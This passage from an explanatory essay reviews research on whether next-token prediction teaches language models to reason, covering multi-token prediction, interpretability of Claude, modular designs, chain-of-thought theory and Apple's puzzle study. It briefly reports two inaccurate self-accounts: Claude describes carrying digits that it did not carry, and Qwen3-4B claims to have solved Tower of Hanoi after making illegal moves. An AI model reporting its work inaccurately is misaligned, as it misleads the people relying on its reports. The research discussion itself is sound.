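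More recent work supports a middle position. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on star-shaped graphs with two paths of five nodes. Next-token training left their accuracy at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Networks that also had to predict the token after next reached 100% with half a million examples, although they still wrote one token at a time when tested. On trees that branch at every node, where copying can't work, next-token training did begin to teach planning, but predicting several tokens ahead still worked better in most settings.

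Their analysis of a two-layer network explains why predicting one extra token can matter so much. Their example is a path with three nodes, a start, a middle and a goal. When the model chooses the middle node, the token after next is the goal, which is already in the prompt. Learning to predict that token teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the link that leads there. Plain next-token training gives the first layer no such separate signal.

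The benefit of predicting several tokens ahead varies a great deal by task. Huang and colleagues had a network predict seven tokens ahead, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 87% on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, but only from 60% to 65% on a number game called Countdown. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on stars with five paths of five nodes, while training a network to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear gave perfect accuracy. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a network run several internal steps ahead before committing to a token, and it substantially outperformed standard training on mazes and Sudoku. All of these networks still learned by predicting text, but they had to predict further ahead. Developers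 of leading models, including DeepSeek, have already adopted multi-token prediction.

### Which reasoning is easiest to learn

Next-token training can also favour one correct method over another. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the shortest route through a graph of up to seven layers, where every link has a length. Networks that had to answer immediately failed on larger, unseen graphs, even after about 340,000 examples. Networks that wrote out a search before answering did much better.

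The researchers compared two ways of searching. An efficient search, which finds the shortest route to every node in one layer before moving to the next, took 33 steps on average. A depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes, then returns and revises earlier results whenever it finds a shorter route, took 58. All the networks were trained on 128 million tokens, so those trained on depth-first searches had about a third fewer graphs to learn from, yet they solved more new ones.

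Length alone doesn't explain this. Writing every step of the efficient search twice made the results slightly worse. Searches that explored the graph in random order did worst of the three orders, although they were longer than the efficient ones. Alberghi and colleagues found that networks did best where they were most confident of the next token. In a depth-first search, each step usually continues the one before, so it is easier to predict. The shorter method, which a teacher would probably have chosen, gave the network a harder prediction problem.

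In one of their experiments, the training searches contained steps repeated at random, and a network that always wrote its most probable next token fell into loops. It averaged 231 steps, compared with 65 in the training examples, and found the best route 18% of the time. When the software instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the average fell to 74 steps and accuracy rose to 81%. The network had learned a usable method, but always choosing the most probable token kept it from applying that method well. In every case, though, the network learned from searches written by the researchers' own program.

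### Procedures learned from documents

Real pretraining text also contains many worked methods, and there is evidence that models learn from them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which of 5 million pretraining documents most affected two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models came from the company Cohere and had 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

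Retraining a model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect. For a document $x$, the influence is

$$I(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $L$ is the loss on the document and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$ estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ gives the effect of that shift on the answer.

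For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Steps of the answer did appear in lower-ranked documents for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly. When the models had to find the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included explanations or computer code for the formula $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$ for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while documents that helped with one factual question rarely helped with another.

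This is good evidence against the view that a language model only replays its training text, at least for simple mathematics. These models seem to have learned something more like the rule for carrying digits than a table of sums. But people had written the procedures down in many documents, and the models applied them to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues also chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They examined only a small part of the pretraining text, so rarer documents that contained the answers might have mattered more. They think this is unlikely, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised solutions.

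Later work has applied the idea without directly repeating the experiment. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training networks on abstract, rule-generated data improves what they then learn from language, code and mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that models do better on mathematics, science and coding when they can look up procedures extracted from earlier solutions. The second result suggests that pretraining leaves many useful procedures unlearned, or at least unused.

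### Orbits without gravitation

The harder case is a rule that isn't written down in the training data. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravitation that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could get from the orbits to the law by prediction alone. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

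They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned the law of gravitation, since the force follows from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched these predictions, and got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force depend only on a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

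Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The networks had often learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move.

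In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing.

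These networks still didn't find Newton's law when they could see 100 earlier positions. Their internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. They had become Keplerians. Only when Liu and colleagues let them see just the last two positions did the force appear, with an R² of about 0.999. The reason lies in the physics. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

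$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^{3}}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $GM$ is the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse without knowing the physics, so a network that sees only two has to calculate something like the last term.

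The networks with the longer view predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, minimising the loss favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law. Newton's law would predict better if another star passed by, but every orbit in the data was an ellipse. Liu and colleagues got a network to learn Newton's law by restricting its input, and they knew which restriction to choose because they already knew the law.

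Unlike these networks, a language model trains on text that contains Newton's law and thousands of worked problems that use it, so the law is more useful for predicting text than it was for predicting ellipses. Next-token training can lead a network to learn such rules, and favors them when they improve many predictions and nothing simpler does as well. But the network may not learn a rule if a shortcut predicts the training data equally well. Two networks can have the same loss even if only one has learned the rule, so to tell them apart we have to test them on unfamiliar cases or examine their internal calculations.

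## Reasoning parts inside the network, learned and designed

A network may develop a part for reasoning during training even if nobody designed one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and reported their findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model had further training after learning to predict text, so prediction alone may not account for what they found.

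Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million *features*, units that are rarely active and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graphed how the features influenced each other, removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The graph describes the second network, so they suppressed or added features in Claude itself to check whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

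The method misses a lot. It copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, and an error term makes up the difference wherever the imitation is inaccurate. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

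### Three traced calculations

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first inferred that the state is Texas. The attribution graph for this prompt contained both a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Claude then named other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", so the second step had used the new state. This is good evidence that Claude's answer depends partly on the chain from city to state to capital. The researchers warn that their diagram simplifies the real mechanism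 considerably.

The second example is a rhyme. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Claude steer the line towards "habit" instead and change the words leading up to the rhyme. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

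Despite Bachmann and Nagarajan's worry, Claude learned to plan a line ahead, at least sometimes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and can't tell whether Claude didn't plan in the others or their tools missed it. Planning a rhyme also involves much less planning than a novelist's backstory does.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Claude had memorised the single-digit sums, but it combined them with an estimate instead of carrying digits. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it still described carrying the one.

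The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The features for 6 and 9 were also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that started at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

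This is fairly close to a reasoning module, because it has a specific job and Claude uses it wherever that job comes up. How Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add, remains unexplained.

### A place for unspoken steps

The Dallas experiment concerned a single question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same kind of inference on 50 questions and three newer Claude models. They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, they calculated

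$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the last layer, at the same position or a later one ($t'\ge t$). They averaged over a thousand prompts, so the result reflects what a pattern of activity usually leads the model to write. Multiplying the activity at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$, and then converting the result into token scores as the last layer does, gives a readable list of words.

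One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list partway through the layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in the smallest model and 70% in the other two.

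Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore used the concept before it had computed the answer. This counts against the possible objection that the "ant" pattern already contains a trace of "6", so that the exchange simply inserts the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists describe in the brain, a small shared store of information that many specialised processes can read. For example, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less consistent in a broader test that also included months, animals and numbers. They worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

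They then removed the ten strongest of these patterns at each position, across a range of layers. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Much of what a language model does therefore seems not to need the workspace, but multi-step inference depends heavily on it.

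According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed the workspace, and it is already present after pretraining. That suggests next-token prediction can produce a structure useful for reasoning, although the main experiments used finished models. The workspace is better described as a store of intermediate results than as a part that draws inferences. It holds about 25 patterns at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. The paper's method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss others.

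### How much of a network anyone can read

Two leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

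Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, is more hopeful. In October 2026 he argued that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked arbitrary. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to cats' faces but not to a snail's shell. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported his estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

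Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called this a solid contribution but thought some of the reaction was overblown, and warned against directly comparing the older and newer percentages. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something else in combination with others. A list of what each neuron does would help in finding reasoning modules, but the same difficulty applies, because an inference depends on how neurons work together.

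### The argument from the brain

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question from neuroscience. It distinguishes *formal* competence, command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Knowing to write "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" takes formal competence, while working out from the sentence that it would be best to keep quiet takes functional competence.

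In people, language and reasoning rely on different parts of the brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, often after a stroke, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

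Mahowald and colleagues argue that being good at language doesn't prove being good at thinking. In their view, next-word prediction teaches formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, and models that use language as people do may need separate mechanisms for each. Developers could build this separation into the network, or it could emerge in training.

The brain evidence supports the first inference well, but it gives weaker support for a rule about machines, because the brain evolved under constraints that computers don't share. For instance, neurons use a lot of energy, and specialisation may save some of it. Mahowald and colleagues also acknowledge that people express much of their knowledge and reasoning in language, so a model can learn a good deal of it from text. Some neuroscientists dispute the separation, or think the case for it relies too heavily on brain imaging.

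Two groups have since looked for the division inside language models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five formal and five functional tasks in five models. For each task they found a *circuit*, the smallest set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is disrupted. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as the theory predicts. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language network like the brain's. The results fit the theory better when the researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Formal circuits were better at other formal tasks than at functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits.

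Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer division with larger models and more tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much a neuron mattered by multiplying the change in its activity between the two problems by the effect of a small change in that activity on the choice of answer. If a neuron's activity rises from 1 to 3, and each unit adds 0.2 to one answer's lead over the other, its estimated effect is 0.4.

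They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. To test whether these neurons mattered, they replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair and measured the damage to other tasks.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
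|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Shared vocabulary could explain part of this, since physics tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of these words but performed no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on being able to do the tasks, although we can't tell from one weak model whether specialisation causes the ability.

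So large networks develop specialised parts without anyone designing them, which weakens the argument that developers have to build such parts in. But the parts Han and colleagues found divide reasoning by subject. Their experiments didn't identify a general planner or a part that checks conclusions, which are the modules that advocates of engineered reasoning usually want.

### Building the division in

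AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried the designed version in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They replaced each layer of a pretrained language model with four parallel copies, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At every layer, a small router selected one copy to process each token. They first trained the copies on a small set of examples whose labels assigned each piece of text to one copy. They then trained the router to make those assignments itself, and finally trained the whole network on a large collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

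The copies specialised. Removing one substantially reduced scores on tests in its own domain, and users can steer the model by sending more tokens to one copy than another, such as to the social copy over the logical one. On reasoning tests that included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model matched or beat comparable models without the division. The design is thus useful for inspecting and controlling a model without reducing its accuracy. It builds on text prediction rather than replacing it, because the copies start from a pretrained predictor and continue to learn from text.

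Two other designs work without language. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has only 27 million weights and no pretraining on text. Its two modules repeatedly update their own internal states. The fast module works on the details for several steps while the slow one, meant for abstract planning, stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update its state, and the fast one starts another round. An outer loop can feed the final state back in for up to 16 passes, improving the answer each time.

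Its developers tested it on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model scored 40% on the first version and 5% on the harder second version. It also solved 55% of a set of very difficult Sudoku puzzles, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

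ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then investigated where this performance came from. On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the second. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original, so the hierarchy contributed little. The outer loop mattered much more, since a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points.

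The score also depended on which puzzles the network trained on. The network receives an identifying code for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle's worked examples before attempting the answer, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. ARC Prize trained a version only on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, and it scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the evaluation puzzles' own examples, and much less from general skills learned on other puzzles.

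Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network, $f$, which has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer, $y$, and a separate set of working notes, $z$. Given a puzzle, $x$, it repeats two steps:

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \text{(six times)},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

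The network first revises its notes using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises the draft using the notes. This smaller model did better than the hierarchical one. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, while ARC Prize measured 40% and 6%. The score on hard Sudoku rose from 55% to 87%, but only in a variant without attention. That variant solved none of the large mazes she tested, while the variant with attention solved 85% of them.

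These were impressive results for such small networks. In May 2025, OpenAI's much larger o3 scored only 3% on the second version of ARC-AGI, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper on the benchmark. General models have since overtaken the specialised designs by a wide margin. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same version, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

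That comparison counts against the idea that puzzles like these need a purpose-built reasoning network. But it doesn't show that text prediction alone is enough, because OpenAI also trains its models on rewards. The small designs are still better evidence about which part helps, since researchers can remove one part at a time. In those designs, repeated revision helped far more than dividing the network into a planner and a worker.

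### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants a more thorough redesign. Besides his objection about accumulating errors, he argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system with separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting it, evaluating outcomes and choosing actions.

The perception module turns what the system observes into an internal description. The action module proposes a sequence of actions, and a *world model* predicts how each would change that description. A cost module scores how undesirable the predicted outcomes are, and the system adjusts the actions until the score is low. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. The world model predicts only the internal description, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every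 leaf on a tree.

Meta has tested part of this proposal on robots. Its researchers trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of the video and having the network predict an internal description of what was missing. They then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal as $s_{\text{goal}}$ and searches for the actions that minimise

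$$\lVert \hat s(a_1,\dots,a_T)-s_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$$

where $\hat s$ is the state that the world model predicts after actions $a_1$ to $a_T$. The search tries many random sequences, keeps the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and tries variations on them.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot-control model that outputs actions directly, succeeded in 15% and 10%. In a separate test of grasping alone, the system grasped the box in only 25% of trials.

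This is evidence for combining a learned world model with a separate planner, at least for short physical tasks. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach. The robot experiments provide little evidence about intellectual work, where specifying the goal in advance is much harder than photographing a cup in the right place. Even for moving the cup, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, so the planner found the movements but did not break the task into steps itself.

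## Reasoning by writing out the steps

The small puzzle networks improved mainly by running the same layers repeatedly. A language model can get a similar benefit without changing its design, by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input. A chain of thought therefore allows more computation than one pass through the layers, and theorists have worked out quite precisely how much more.

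### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which runs once per pass. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, so a longer prompt gets more total computation but no more sequential steps, where each step uses the result of the one before. When the model writes a token, that token enters the first layer in the next pass, so any result it records can go through all the layers again.

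Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps the cups at two positions at a time:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | C A E D B |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

A model that writes out the order after each swap needs only the previous order and the next swap at each step. If it has to give the final order immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and about twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so any given network will fail on a long enough list.

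*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes out. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only slightly more, at best |
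| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can, including the cup puzzle |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup puzzle falls outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

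The proof of the positive results uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer looks up the most recent token that records a write there. So a calculation that takes the machine t steps takes the transformer about t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate t written steps on an input of length n in roughly n² + t² operations, so a polynomial number of steps can't go beyond P.

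These are idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also require attention that averages equally over the positions it selects and ignores the current position, and a slightly more general version of the step that rescales numbers between layers. The limits do not depend on these extra assumptions.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do. Without written steps, such a network can't even tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of ones. With T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate. The proof allows a different network for each input length,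 but developers train a single network for all lengths.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One task, like the cup puzzle, was to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. Networks that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. The networks that wrote out steps might have done better only because they received more information in training, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. These still did badly. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 3 and dividing by 101, this gives 9, 81, 97 and 16. A single-layer network could do this when it wrote out the steps.

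But a proof that a transformer can express a calculation shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own results. Li and colleagues' networks learned from steps that the researchers had designed, and nobody can supply the steps of a discovery in advance. Writing out the steps can also take too many tokens to be practical. A calculation that takes n³ steps would need a trillion of them for an input of 10,000 tokens.

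The theorems remove one argument for a separate reasoning module, since an ordinary transformer that writes out its work can in principle run any efficient algorithm. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can do this reliably over many steps.

### Whether errors pile up

LeCun's objection about accumulating errors applies to written steps. If each step is right with probability p and errors are never corrected, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. Reducing the error rate to one in a thousand raises the chance for 1,000 steps to 37%, but the chance for 10,000 steps is still less than 0.01%.

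This calculation assumes that errors are permanent and independent, and the result depends heavily on the first assumption. If a model makes an error on 1% of its steps but later corrects 99% of those errors, only 0.01% of steps contain a lasting error, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Raschka's model corrected itself in this way when it tried 5 and 5 before settling on 3 and 7.

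Not every model corrects its mistakes as it writes out the steps. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, it takes at least 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23 and continued with 40 more invalid steps, and its output ended with the claim that all the disks had reached the right peg.

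Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the other assumption. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing lists, doing arithmetic and solving the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts in all. Independent errors did not fit the results well. The researchers suggest that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies add up across the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. On this account, accuracy a depends on the length of the task, c, as

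$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where γ is the incomplete gamma function, Γ is the complete one, r measures the noise and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If q is 2, the formula reduces to $a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares this with independent errors, with r chosen so that the two agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
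|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.5% |

Their formula gives near-perfect accuracy on short tasks, then a sharp drop, then a long tail. It fitted most of the tasks closely, but deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one. Its derivation is rough and relies on several simplifying assumptions. Still, the results are good evidence that LeCun's arithmetic gets the shape of the decline wrong, although he is right that these models become less reliable as a task gets longer.

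### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a much sharper decline. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger, and used a program to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, in at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
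| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change sides, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Around 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the smallest puzzles, versions of the models that did not write out their reasoning did as well as or better than the versions that did. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest ones. Near the puzzle size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

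Two other results are harder to explain as accumulated slips. Claude made about 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the same rule applies to both. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping also did not improve when the prompt included the full solution method, so that the models only had to follow it.

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, argued that the experiment had measured typing more than reasoning. Lawsen made three main points:

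- A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't fit within a model's output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to find one.
- Several models did very well on 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, though he ran only a few trials.

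Apple was clearly wrong on the second point, and the revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, so the mistake doesn't explain their failures.

The output limit is a weaker objection. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. To check whether random sampling caused the failures, they also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

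The third point is the most interesting because the program shows that a model can state the right method for a puzzle even when it can't carry out that method by hand. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one takes little understanding. That may well be true of the Tower of Hanoi, but then the puzzle is a poor test of whether a model can come up with a method, though a reasonable test of whether it can follow one for hundreds of steps. Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation of such execution failures that involves no collapse of reasoning.

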